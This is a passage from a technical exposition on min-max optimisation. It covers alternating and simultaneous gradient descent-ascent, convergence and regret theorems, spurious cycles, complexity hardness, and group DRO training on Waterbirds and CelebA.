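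| κ_θφ | Simultaneous | Alternating, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 400 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,200 | 20,200 |

When κ_θφ is below about √κ_θ + √κ_φ, which is 20 here, each player's own curvature dominates, and both schedules behave much like ordinary gradient descent. Above this threshold, the interaction dominates. The threshold is a second way to tell strong interaction from weak, one that does not depend on the learning rate.

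The measured number of gradient evaluations follows the theory closely. Lee and colleagues ran simultaneous and alternating steps on random quadratic games with 100 parameters per player and κ_θ = κ_φ = 100. When κ_θφ rose from 100 to 200, the number of gradient evaluations needed rose from about 104,000 to 417,000 for simultaneous steps, a factor of four, and from 568 to 777 for alternating steps.

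Earlier theory described behaviour close to the solution, where any smooth game is approximately quadratic and the eigenvalue method from the test game applies. Zhang and colleagues used a single condition number κ = L/μ, where L is the largest curvature or coupling and μ is the smallest curvature. They proved that simultaneous steps need on the order of κ² iterations and alternating steps on the order of κ. At κ = 100, their guaranteed rates imply about 92,000 simultaneous steps to cut the distance to the solution tenfold, against about 460 alternating steps. They attribute the gap to eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, which correspond to rotation around the solution. Rotation forces simultaneous steps to use a learning rate of about μ/(2L²), while alternating steps can use 1/(2L).

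Zhang and colleagues also treat the case in which only the adversary has curvature, as in the penalised test game. Both schedules still converge near the solution, provided that every change in the learner's parameters changes the adversary's gradient. The coupling therefore helps convergence as well as hindering it. In the test game, the worst-case loss is c²θ²/(2μ), so all the learner's curvature comes from the adversary's response to θ, and with c = 0, θ would never change.

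Written in terms of a single κ, the global bound of Lee and colleagues for alternating steps grows like κ^1.5, while the local rate grows like κ. They estimated from numerical worst-case searches that the iteration count grows like about κ^1.4 for alternating steps and κ^1.99 for simultaneous ones. They conjecture that alternating steps need more than order κ iterations in some non-quadratic game. Zhang and colleagues found the κ rate globally, by a computer-aided search, for games in which the players interact only through a product term like cθφ. Whether or not the conjecture holds, alternating steps converge faster than simultaneous ones under strong coupling, but how much faster is an open question.

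### The last iterate and the average iterate

Without penalties, alternating steps circle, but the centre of the circle is the solution. The *last iterate* is the pair of parameters at the end of training, and the *average iterate* is the average of the parameters over all steps. In the game θφ, the learner's step at time t changes θ by −ηφ_t. Adding up T steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t = \frac{\theta_0 - \theta_T}{\eta T}$$

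Alternation keeps θ bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The same argument applied to the adversary's steps shows that the average θ shrinks at the same rate. In the run from θ = 0.5 with η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps the average φ is within about 0.01 of zero and the average θ within about 0.005. The last θ can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on when the run stops. The formula also holds for simultaneous steps, but it does not give a useful bound there because θ_T grows exponentially.

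The usual yardstick in games with bounded choices is the *duality gap*, another name for the Nash gap introduced earlier. For a pair (θ, φ) it is

$$\max_{\phi'} L(\theta, \phi') \;-\; \min_{\theta'} L(\theta', \phi)$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both θ and φ lie between −1 and 1, the gap in the test game is |θ| + |φ|.

Theorems about the gap mostly concern *matrix games*, in which each player spreads probability over a finite list of options and a table gives the loss for every pair of options. In one example, the learner chooses between models A and B, the other player chooses between the majority and minority groups, and the table contains four error rates. The test game is also a matrix game, in which the learner mixes the models at θ = 1 and θ = −1. Matrix games are *bilinear* because the average loss is linear in each player's probabilities when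 the other's stay fixed.

For simultaneous steps in matrix games, the known guarantee is that the gap of the average iterate shrinks like 1/√T. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved that alternating steps reach 1/T if the game has an *interior* equilibrium, where both players give every option some probability, or if the run starts close enough to an equilibrium in any matrix game. Making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps at 1/T and a hundred times as many at 1/√T. Game-solving programs, including those that beat the best human poker players, had already used alternation for years as a numerical trick, with little theory to explain its success.

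The proof generalises the conserved quantity E. In a matrix game, probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the circling players sometimes hit a boundary. In rock-paper-scissors, Nan and colleagues observed two phases. At first the path hits the edges of the allowed region, and each collision lowers E. Once the path is small enough to miss the edges, E stays constant and the players circle forever. The gap of the average falls slowly in the first phase and like 1/T in the second. When the game has an interior equilibrium, the total damage that collisions do to the average is at most the total drop in E, which is finite.

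That argument fails when the equilibrium gives some options zero probability, because E can then rise as well as fall. The game between A and B is of this kind: at its equilibrium, the learner always plays B and the adversary always picks the minority. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, removed the restriction in September 2026. From every start, in every finite matrix game and after any number of steps T, the average iterate of alternating steps has a gap of at most

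$$\frac{15}{2\eta T}$$

if η is small enough. The proof comes with a version that the proof checker Lean has verified.

How small η must be depends on the game, and a small η can make the guaranteed convergence much slower. The limit on η gets smaller as either of two quantities does: the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to an option it uses, and the smallest margin by which an unused option is worse. For A and B, the narrowest margin is the two points between B's 10% error on the majority and its 12% error on the minority. This restricts η to about 0.019, which makes the guaranteed gap about 400/T, so the guarantee falls below one percentage point only after 40,000 steps. The actual run is much quicker. Both models do worse on the minority, so the adversary always shifts weight towards it, and the learner soon prefers B. From an even start, both players reach the equilibrium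 after roughly 1,400 steps and stay there.

The last iterate converges in that game because the adversary has an option that is always better. The iterates can circle forever only if there is an equilibrium in which neither player has such an option. Nan and colleagues (2026) prove that convergence then requires averaging, and use the test game as an example. From θ = 0.5, φ = 0, the gap of the last iterate never falls below 0.5, while the gap of the average is at most 25/T at the learning rate of 0.1 used above. In their second example, where players choose points in a disc, the gap stays at its largest possible value at every step, whatever the learning rate.

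This result is awkward for training a model, because the user keeps a single θ. For a linear classifier, averaging the parameters over the run also averages the scores, and the theory of convex losses covers the averaged model. For a deep network, averaging two good settings of the weights can give a bad one. Some modified updates converge without averaging. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) proves this for alternating steps that also subtract part of the previous move. Extragradient, optimistic methods and the Alex-GDA variant of Lee and colleagues also converge without averaging on the test game.

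The theorems also assume exact gradients, but minibatch gradients are noisy. In the game θφ, if every gradient carries an independent error with standard deviation σ, alternating steps raise E by 2η²σ² per step on average. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, E doubles after about 1,250 steps in the run that starts at E = 0.25. The ellipse slowly widens, and the error of the average then shrinks only like 1/√T. A penalty on the adversary counteracts the widening, but the players keep moving around the solution at a distance that depends on the noise.

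### Guarantees against any opponent

The results so far assume both players follow the same rule, but in practice one may use a different optimiser or a closed-form reply. *Regret* measures what a player can guarantee alone. It is the player's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. If both players' regret grows more slowly than T, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Against a hostile opponent, ordinary regret grows like √T even with only two options, which explains the 1/√T rate.

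When players alternate, each move faces the opponent's moves immediately before and after it. *Alternating regret* therefore counts each loss twice, once for the choice the player made before seeing it and once for the choice made after. Seeing the loss before the second choice makes regret easier to keep low, and *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, August 2026) settled how much easier. With *d* options and losses between −1 and 1, it gives an algorithm whose alternating regret is at most 8 log *d*, however many rounds are played. For ten options, that is about 18. The best earlier bounds grew like the cube root of the number of rounds, T. When both players use the algorithm, the gap of their average play shrinks in proportion to log *d*/T.

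No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, independently proved the same rates and gave a simple reason why some regret is inevitable. The opponent secretly picks a best option before the game starts. In each round it reveals which half of the remaining candidates contains that option by giving that half a low loss. The player cannot know which half will survive, so on average it puts at least half its weight on the wrong options and loses at least one unit. After about log₂ *d* rounds only one candidate is left, so the player knows the best option.

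The algorithm that achieves the 8 log *d* bound is a modified form of exponential weights, the rule that also gives the best reply under a KL penalty. It computes weights from past losses, then shifts some weight away from options that did badly in the latest round, because that loss will count again. Without this correction, exponential weights cannot do better than the cube-root rate. The bound does not cover plain gradient steps.

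For convex losses over a continuous set of *d* parameters, Tao and Zheng prove a regret bound of order *d* log(1 + T/*d*), which is the best possible. The bound is much more useful for an adversary that weights ten groups than for a learner with a million parameters. With *d* = 1,000,000 and T = 100,000, the expression is about 95,000, almost as large as the number of rounds, so it does not guarantee a small average regret per round. Other methods also reach a 1/T rate. Zhang points to later papers that prove constant regret for players who move simultaneously, and optimistic methods had already reached 1/T in matrix games. The advantage of alternation is that it needs only ordinary gradient steps.

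## What can be proved when the model is a neural network?

The guarantees for the test games depend on how the learner's loss curves in θ. If the loss curves upwards, gradient steps move θ back towards the solution. If it is linear, as in the game θφ, averaging the iterates works because the worst-case loss is convex, so its value at the average of several θ is never higher than the average of its values at those θ. A neural network's loss can curve downwards near the solution. Gradient steps then move θ away from it, and averaging the weights may not help.

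Theorems for neural networks therefore guarantee only an *ε-stationary point* of the worst-case loss Φ, meaning a point θ where the gradient ∇Φ(θ) has length at most ε. Ordinary training on fixed data has the same kind of guarantee, which does not ensure a low loss. In Słowik and Bottou's example, the two groups' losses are tanh(1 + *w*) and tanh(1 − *w*), and the slope of Φ at *w* = 3 is only 0.0013. That point is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01, but its worst-case loss is 0.999, compared with 0.76 at the best *w*.

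The size of the gradient is a poor test if Φ has kinks, as a maximum over groups usually does. For Φ(θ) = |θ|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution, so even a θ one millionth away from it fails. The usual remedy is to measure the slope of a smoothed version of Φ, the *Moreau envelope*:

$$\Phi_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{w}\ \Big\{ \Phi(w) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|w - \theta\|^2 \Big\}$$

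The envelope of |θ| is θ²/(2λ) near zero, so its slope θ/λ shrinks as θ approaches the solution. If the envelope's slope at θ is at most ε in magnitude, then some point within ελ of θ is stationary for Φ itself to within ε.

### Why the adversary may have to move faster

A small example shows what can go wrong before any global theorem comes into play. Take

$$L(\theta, \phi) = -\theta^2 + 2\theta\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2$$

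The adversary's best reply is φ = 2θ, which gives Φ(θ) = θ², so the right answer is θ = 0. In the limit of very small steps, GDA becomes a continuous flow. The *timescale ratio* r is the adversary's learning rate divided by the learner's, and the flow is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\theta - 2\phi, \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = r\,(2\theta - \phi)$$

The Jacobian, the matrix of coefficients in these equations, has rows (2, −2) and (2r, −r). The flow converges to zero exactly when both eigenvalues have negative real parts, which for a 2 × 2 matrix means a negative trace and a positive determinant. The determinant, 2r, is always positive. The trace is 2 − r, so GDA reaches the right answer only if r is greater than 2.

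| Timescale ratio r | Eigenvalues | Path from a nearby start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | Spirals outwards |
| 2 | ±2i | Circles forever |
| 4 | −1 ± 2.65i | Spirals inwards |
| 100 | −2.1 and −95.9 | φ jumps to about 2θ, then both shrink to zero |

The 2 in the trace comes from the learner's term −θ², which pushes θ away from zero. As in Jin and colleagues' example, only the adversary's response counters that push, and a slow adversary responds too late. As r grows, φ stays closer to 2θ and the learner's motion approaches gradient descent on Φ, which shrinks θ at a rate of 2.

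The same calculation works for any pair of one-parameter players near a stationary point. Let A be the curvature of the objective in θ, C the coupling, and B > 0 the amount by which the objective curves downwards in φ. The trace is −A − rB, and the determinant is

$$rB\Big(A + \frac{C^2}{B}\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the curvature of Φ. GDA therefore converges locally wherever Φ curves upwards, provided the adversary is fast enough, and never settles where Φ curves downwards. Any ratio works if A is positive, but if A is negative, as in the example, r must exceed −A/B. If gradients change by at most ℓ per unit of distance and the objective curves downwards in φ by at least μ, then −A/B is at most κ = ℓ/μ, so a ratio above κ is always enough. For players with many parameters, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024)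 cites a 2022 result that a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient for local convergence.

Alternation reduces the required ratio only slightly. When the learner's learning rate is 0.05, the ratio in the example must exceed 2.22 for simultaneous steps and 1.82 for alternating steps. Both thresholds approach 2 as the learning rate shrinks.

### The two-timescale theorem

Local analysis covers only starting points near a solution. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved a guarantee from any start for simultaneous steps with a fast adversary, without assuming that the loss is convex in θ. It requires the following:

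- The gradients of L change by at most ℓ per unit of distance.
- For every θ, L is strongly concave in φ, with curvature at least μ.
- The adversary chooses from a convex set of bounded diameter D.
- Φ is bounded below.

In the 2024 version, the learning rates are

$$a = \frac{1}{16(\kappa+1)^2\,\ell}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\ell}$$

for the learner and the adversary respectively, so the timescale ratio is of order κ². If Δ is the gap between the starting value of Φ and its minimum, the method finds an ε-stationary point of Φ within a number of gradient evaluations of order

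$$\frac{\kappa^2 \ell \Delta + \kappa\,\ell^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

A rough calculation explains the κ². One adversary step removes about 1/κ of the distance to the best reply. A learner step of length *s* moves the best reply by at most κ*s*, so the adversary's lag, meaning its distance from the best reply, settles at no more than about κ²*s*. This lag causes an error of at most ℓκ²*s* in the learner's gradient. Since *s* is *a* times the length of that gradient, the error is guaranteed to stay smaller than the gradient only if *a* is below about 1/(κ²ℓ). The proof bounds the sum of the lags over the whole run, because the adversary may be far from its best reply at any single step.

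If L is concave in φ but not strongly concave, this argument fails. The best reply can jump from one group to another after a tiny change in θ, so the distance to it is a poor measure of the adversary's progress. Lin and colleagues instead track the adversary's shortfall in loss, Φ(θ) − L(θ, φ), which cannot jump as long as the learner's gradients are bounded. They divide the run into blocks short enough that θ hardly moves, and within each block they compare the adversary with one fixed good reply. This analysis requires the learner to move much more slowly than under strong concavity.

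| L as a function of φ | Timescale ratio | Evaluations, exact gradients | Evaluations, minibatch gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Order κ² | Order κ²/ε² | Order κ³/ε⁴ |
| Only concave | Order 1/ε⁴ | Order 1/ε⁶ | Order 1/ε⁸ |

Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of evaluations by a hundred in the table's best case and by a hundred million in its worst. These results assume smooth gradients, which rules out ReLU activations because they put kinks in the loss. In 2024, Lin and colleagues extended the guarantees to objectives with kinks, using on the order of 1/ε⁶ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, when the adversary is strongly concave and 1/ε⁸ when it is concave.

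The table gives a practical reason to penalise an adversary that weights groups. Without a penalty, the objective is linear in the weights and falls in the bottom row. A KL penalty makes it strongly concave. The KL penalty violates the smoothness condition, because its curvature is unbounded as a weight approaches zero, but later theorems allow for this. When the adversary is itself a neural network, including one that learns a map for moving data points, the objective is generally not concave in the adversary's parameters, so neither row applies.

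### What the theorem leaves out

At least one iterate in the run is guaranteed to be ε-stationary, but it may not be the last one. The paper's algorithm returns an iterate picked at random from the run. Lin and colleagues note that practitioners usually instead stop when the learning curve flattens.

The guarantee also covers only θ, so it does not contradict the circling in the game θφ. Suppose φ must lie between −1 and 1, the learner's learning rate is 0.001 and the adversary's is 0.1. The players still circle, and φ swings between −1 and 1 forever, but θ stays within about 0.1 of zero. In general, the width of the learner's swing is about 1/√r. For convex-concave problems, the 2019 paper suggests running the method twice, once with a fast adversary to find θ and once with a fast learner to find φ. Together, these θ and φ form an approximate equilibrium.

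The prescribed learning rates are far smaller than those used in practice. In the example −θ² + 2θφ − φ²/2, ℓ is about 3.56 and μ is 1, so the formula sets the adversary's learning rate at about 333 times the learner's, but any ratio above 2 works. With the adversary's learning rate at 0.5, alternating steps halve the distance to the solution about every 3 steps at a ratio of 4 and about every 230 steps at a ratio of 333. The prescribed rates are even smaller in the concave case. If ε = 0.1 and all the problem's constants equal 1, the theorem sets the learner's learning rate at about 0.00000002.

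In their experiments, Lin and colleagues ran two-timescale GDA with the adversary's learning rate set to 20 times the learner's. They trained image classifiers on three small data sets against an adversary that altered the images and was penalised for large changes. They compared this method with a nested loop that took 20 adversary steps per learner step at equal learning rates. Two-timescale GDA reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three data sets, by the widest margin on CIFAR-10. In both methods, the adversary's total learning rate per learner step was 20 times the learner's. The experiment therefore supports spreading the learner's movement over many small steps, but it does not test the ratio of order κ² in the theorem.

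A later convergence theorem for adversaries that design training environments builds on this result.

### Alternating steps

Boţ and Böhm, in *Alternating Proximal-Gradient Steps for (Stochastic) Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved the corresponding guarantees for alternating steps, with the same rates as in the table above. In the convex-concave case, by contrast, alternation is provably faster. They say they could not show a better rate and that alternation improves only the constants in their analysis. A plausible reason is that the learner in the theorem moves so slowly that the adversary is almost the same one step later.

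Their version applies even more widely. It lets the adversary's penalty be a separate term, which the algorithm handles with a *proximal step* that finds the best trade-off between a low penalty and staying close to the result of the gradient step. The penalty then need not be smooth, so it can be a KL penalty. When the objective is strongly concave, their theorem also does not require the adversary's choices to be bounded. It therefore covers the example exactly, with a prescribed ratio of about 62.

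Concavity can be replaced by the weaker *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, which requires half the squared length of the adversary's gradient to be at least μ times the adversary's shortfall from its best possible value. The objective may then curve upwards in places, but it has no local peaks below the global maximum where gradient ascent could stop. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that alternating steps reach an approximate saddle point under a version of this condition for constrained players. The learning rates are again of order 1/(κ²ℓ) for the learner and 1/ℓ for the adversary.

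### Smoothing the learner's path

Instead of slowing the learner down, one can hold it near its own recent past. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, keep a second copy *z* of the learner's parameters and replace the objective with

$$K(\theta, z; \phi) = L(\theta, \phi) + \frac{p}{2}\|\theta - z\|^2$$

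Each iteration has three updates:

```
SMOOTHED GDA
repeat:
    θ = θ − a·∇θ K(θ, z; φ)
    φ = φ + b·∇φ K(θ, z; φ)      # already uses the new θ
    z = z + β·(θ − z)            # β is small
```

The added term curves upwards in θ, so if *p* is larger than the largest downward curvature of L, K is strongly convex in θ and the game for a fixed *z* is convex-concave. The copy *z* moves slowly towards the solution of that game, which is approximately descent on a smoothed version of Φ. With β = 1, *z* always equals the current θ, so the added term has no effect and the method is ordinary alternating GDA.

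In the example, smoothing can replace a faster adversary. At equal learning rates the plain flow spirals outwards, but with a small β it converges for any *p* above 1. Smoothing also stops the circling in the game θφ. With both learning rates at 0.1, *p* = 1 and β = 0.01, the distance to the solution halves about every 61 steps, with no averaging of the final parameters.

In worst-group training, which minimises the largest of finitely many losses, smoothed GDA needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations, the best possible order for gradient-based methods. The theorem assumes that the iterates stay bounded and that, at every stationary solution, each group with zero weight has a strictly lower loss than the worst group. For concave adversaries in general, the number of iterations is of order 1/ε⁴.

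These figures are for reaching *game stationarity*, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. A pair (θ, φ) is game-stationary when both players' gradients are small, after accounting for the constraints on their choices. This is easier to achieve than stationarity of Φ. According to Lin and colleagues, when the objective is only concave in the adversary's variable, a pair must be game-stationary to order ε² to ensure that θ is ε-stationary for Φ. With that conversion, the figures for smoothed GDA become 1/ε⁴ for a finite set of groups and 1/ε⁸ in general, so the general guarantee is no better than that of two-timescale GDA with exact gradients.

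Nested-loop methods have better guarantees than plain single-loop GDA. When the adversary is strongly concave, any gradient method needs at least order √κ/ε² evaluations, and several nested methods match this up to logarithmic factors. At κ = 100, that is a thousand times fewer evaluations than κ²/ε², ignoring constants. A modified smoothed GDA needs order κ/ε². When the adversary is only concave, the best nested methods need about 1/ε³. Boţ and Böhm observe that deep learning practitioners have mostly not adopted nested methods, partly because they are complicated.

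Recent work aims to close the gap with single-loop methods, which make a fixed number of simple updates per iteration. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) seeks the best possible oracle complexity under both measures. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) has the same aim for minibatch gradients, where the baseline is the κ³/ε⁴ complexity of two-timescale GDA.

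### Cycles that attract the algorithm

All these theorems need the adversary's side to be concave or at least free of false peaks. Without that, GDA can settle into a loop that contains no stationary point at all. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, call such a loop a spurious attractor and give an example that barely differs from the game θφ:

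$$L(\theta, \phi) = \theta\phi + c\Big(\frac{\phi^2}{2} - \frac{\phi^4}{4}\Big), \qquad c > 0 \text{ small}$$

The only stationary point is θ = 0, φ = 0. Under the continuous flow with equal learning rates, the squared distance from it changes at the rate 2*c*(φ² − φ⁴). On a circle of radius R, φ² averages R²/2 and φ⁴ averages 3R⁴/8, so the distance grows if R² is below 4/3 and shrinks if it is above. Every path that starts anywhere else therefore ends up near a circle of radius 1.15.

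The learner's parameter keeps swinging between about −1.15 and 1.15, although θ = 0 minimises Φ. With *c* = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.0025 at θ = 0 and about 4.3 at the ends of the swing. A faster adversary narrows the learner's swing, as in the game θφ. When the adversary is 100 times faster than the learner, θ stays within about 0.12 of zero, but the players still circle.

Changing the update rule does not remove the problem. Hsieh and colleagues prove that a broad family of algorithms follows the same continuous flow in the long run, provided the learning rates shrink over time at a suitable pace. The family includes simultaneous and alternating GDA, versions with several steps per turn, and the extragradient and optimistic methods that do converge on θφ. If the flow has an attracting loop and the run starts close enough to it, all of these methods converge to the loop with high probability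 when their learning rates are small. The same theory explains why an algorithm may miss a good solution:

$$L(\theta, \phi) = \theta(\phi - 0.45) + g(\theta) - g(\phi), \qquad g(z) = \frac{z^2}{4} - \frac{z^4}{2} + \frac{z^6}{6}$$

This objective has a stable solution near θ = 0.08, φ = 0.4. A loop around the solution repels nearby paths, and a second loop further out attracts them. A run that starts outside the inner loop is very unlikely to reach the solution. Hsieh and colleagues found similar failures in tests with constant learning rates and with Adam, which adapts the learning rate for each parameter. Averaging the iterates made the run appear to settle, but at a point that was not stationary.

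Both examples have one parameter per player, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such loops occur in large-scale training. The examples still show that a run can settle into steady behaviour without solving the min-max problem.

### How hard the general problem is

For the worst objectives, complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm would avoid the loops. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies a local version of equilibrium, a pair (θ, φ) from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is below √(2ε/ℓ), but the paper proves that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary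 game whose players' interests are not exactly opposed.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a lower bound that does not rest on any unproved assumption about PPAD. In the worst case, an algorithm that learns about the objective only by querying its value and gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, the number of parameters, ℓ and the steepest slope of the objective. By contrast, ordinary minimisation of a function with values between −1 and 1 finds an approximate local minimum, in the same sense, with on the order of ℓ/ε queries.

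In minimisation, every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so the path can never return to where it started. A min-max problem lacks this measure of progress because one player's step lowers the objective and the other's raises it, so the path can close into a loop.

The 2020 proof needed constraints that tie the two players' choices together, but in most training schemes the data the adversary may choose do not depend on θ. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard without such constraints, when each parameter of either player only has to lie between 0 and 1. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that when constraints do tie the players together, the problem can be hard even for an objective that is linear in each player's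 parameters, if the two players face different constraints.

These are worst-case results. They rule out a single efficient method that works for every smooth objective, unless all PPAD problems are easy, but they do not show that any particular neural-network problem is hard. They also don't conflict with the two-timescale theorem, which assumes a concave adversary and guarantees only a stationary θ. A theorem that guarantees more has to use special structure in the problem.

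### Hidden convexity in very wide networks

One such structure is that a network's loss is often convex in the network's outputs even though it isn't convex in the weights. The squared error of a prediction is a simple case. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis used this in 2025 to prove convergence to a full Nash equilibrium when both players are neural networks. If F is the output of the learner's network and G the output of the adversary's, their objective has the form

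$$L(\theta, \phi) = I_1(F_\theta) + I_2(F_\theta, G_\phi) - I_3(G_\phi)$$

The terms I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex in the outputs, and the coupling I₂ is linear in each player's output. In terms of outputs, this is the damped game in which alternating steps converge quickly. The paper calls it a *hidden* convex-concave game because the players adjust weights rather than outputs.

Hidden convexity alone does not rule out stationary points that are not optimal. A model with a single weight θ, output θ² and loss (θ² − 1)² has zero gradient at θ = 0, although the loss there is 1 and its minimum is 0. The loss is convex in the output, but at θ = 0 a small change in the weight does not change the output to first order. For larger networks, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the least responsive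 direction. If it stays above a fixed positive value for both networks, the objective satisfies the PL condition on both sides, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof shows that very wide networks have this property at the start of training and keep it. With suitable random initial weights, the Jacobians are well behaved within some distance of the starting point, and the total path that alternating GDA takes is shorter than that distance. The learning rates are of order μ²/ℓ³ for the learner and 1/ℓ for the adversary, so the timescale ratio is again of order (ℓ/μ)². Both networks then approach the equilibrium exponentially fast, with high probability over the initial weights. Alternation matters for this proof because simultaneous steps with equal learning rates can diverge in such games.

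The requirements are strict:

| | Theorem | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One hidden layer, smooth activation | Many layers, often with ReLU |
| Width | At least order μ²n³/d hidden units, for n examples with d inputs each | Far smaller |
| Initial weights | Gaussian, with a limit on their variance | Similar |
| Schedule | Single alternating steps | Often a nested loop |

The required width is the largest obstacle. With μ = 1 and constants ignored, 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each require 10 million hidden units. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, require about 280 billion. The paper describes the choice of schedule as its most benign assumption and the architecture as the main gap between its theory and practice. It suggests that smooth substitutes for ReLU, such as GeLU, make the activation condition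 less restrictive.

The form of the objective also limits what can be proved about training on shifted data. When an adversary reweights examples, each weight multiplies a loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, that is not linear in the learner's output. The coupling I₂ therefore does not have the required form, even if the learner is wide enough.

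## What happens when the adversary only reweights existing data?

The simplest adversary assigns one weight to each group of training examples, so it can only produce mixtures of existing data. The standard algorithm for training against it is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

### One step of group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues alternate single steps of the learner and the adversary. In the pseudocode, q[g] is the weight on group g, *a* is the learner's learning rate and *b* is the adversary's step size.

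```
GROUP DRO
start with equal weights q
repeat:
    pick a group g at random and an example x from it
    q[g] = q[g] · exp(b · ℓ(θ; x))
    q = q / sum(q)
    θ = θ − a · q[g] · ∇θ ℓ(θ; x)      # already uses the new q
```

The weight update is called *exponentiated gradient ascent*. The gradient of the objective with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss. The algorithm multiplies the weight by the exponential of this gradient instead of adding the gradient to it, which keeps every weight positive, and then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual because ordinary training already computes the losses.

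Training batches usually contain several groups, so the algorithm can update all their weights at once. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 1.0 and 0.2. With *b* = 1, the update multiplies their weights by 2.72 and 1.22, and the harder group's share becomes 2.72/3.94 = 0.69. With *b* = 5 the factors are 148.4 and 2.72, and the share is 0.98. Later updates compound the first one:

| Step size *b* | Harder group's share after 1 update | After 10 updates with the same losses |
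|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.98 | Almost exactly 1 |

A small step size therefore delays the concentration of weight but doesn't prevent it. The update has the same formula as the best reply under a KL penalty of strength 1/*b*. But in the update, the penalty measures distance from the previous weights instead of from the groups' true proportions, so nothing pulls the weights back towards those proportions.

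When the algorithm draws one group at a time, even an easy group gains weight when it is drawn. In the example, drawing the easier group raises its share from 0.5 to 0.55, while drawing the harder group instead raises that group's share to 0.73. The harder group ends up with more weight over many draws, but the weights fluctuate. Sagawa and colleagues still found this steadier than an earlier algorithm that chose the group with the highest average loss at every step.

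### Why the weights do not settle by themselves

Because the objective is linear in the weights, the adversary's gain from shifting weight to a higher-loss group does not shrink as that group's weight grows. If one group's loss is 0.8 higher than another's, moving 1% of the total weight to it from the other raises the objective by 0.008, whether the group already has 10% of the weight or 90%. The weights stop moving only when the losses are equal. When reducing one group's loss raises the other's, the model and the weights cycle as in the game θφ, and the exponential form of the update does not prevent this.

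Sagawa and colleagues therefore prove convergence only for the average iterate and only for convex losses. With *m* groups and T steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters is within order *m*√(log *m*/T) of the best possible, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of *m*² log *m*/ε² examples. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022) proves that every algorithm needs at least order *m*/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of 68 when there are 22 groups.

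A penalty on the weights can damp the cycle, as in the game θφ. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) applies one to an adversary that has a separate weight for every training example. Computing these weights on a minibatch alone would distort them, so DRAGO stores a recent loss, weight and gradient for each example. Each step refreshes one block of stored values in a fixed rotation and uses randomly chosen blocks to correct for stale values.

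If the losses are smooth and convex and both the learner and the adversary are penalised, the expected distance to the solution shrinks geometrically. When the adversary's penalty limits the convergence rate, making that penalty 100 times weaker multiplies the bound on the number of steps by ten. The theorem does not cover neural networks. The algorithm would also be awkward to use with them because it must store either a gradient for every example or many past copies of the learner's parameters.

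### A model that fits its data leaves no signal

Sagawa and colleagues trained image networks on the Waterbirds pictures and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network must tell blond hair from dark. Each group combines a label with a potentially misleading feature, the background in Waterbirds or the person's gender in CelebA. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds and 1,387 of 162,770 in CelebA. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group.

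At that point every group's loss is close to zero. If two groups have equal weight and losses of 0.001 and 0.0002, an update with *b* = 1 raises the first group's weight only from 0.5 to 0.5002. The learner's gradients are also close to zero, so a different set of weights would barely change the model. The remaining errors occur only on new pictures, so the training losses don't reflect them.

Sagawa and colleagues restored the signal by preventing the network from fitting everything. They either put a much stronger penalty on large parameters or stopped training early. The table gives robust accuracy, meaning test accuracy on the worst group:

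| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
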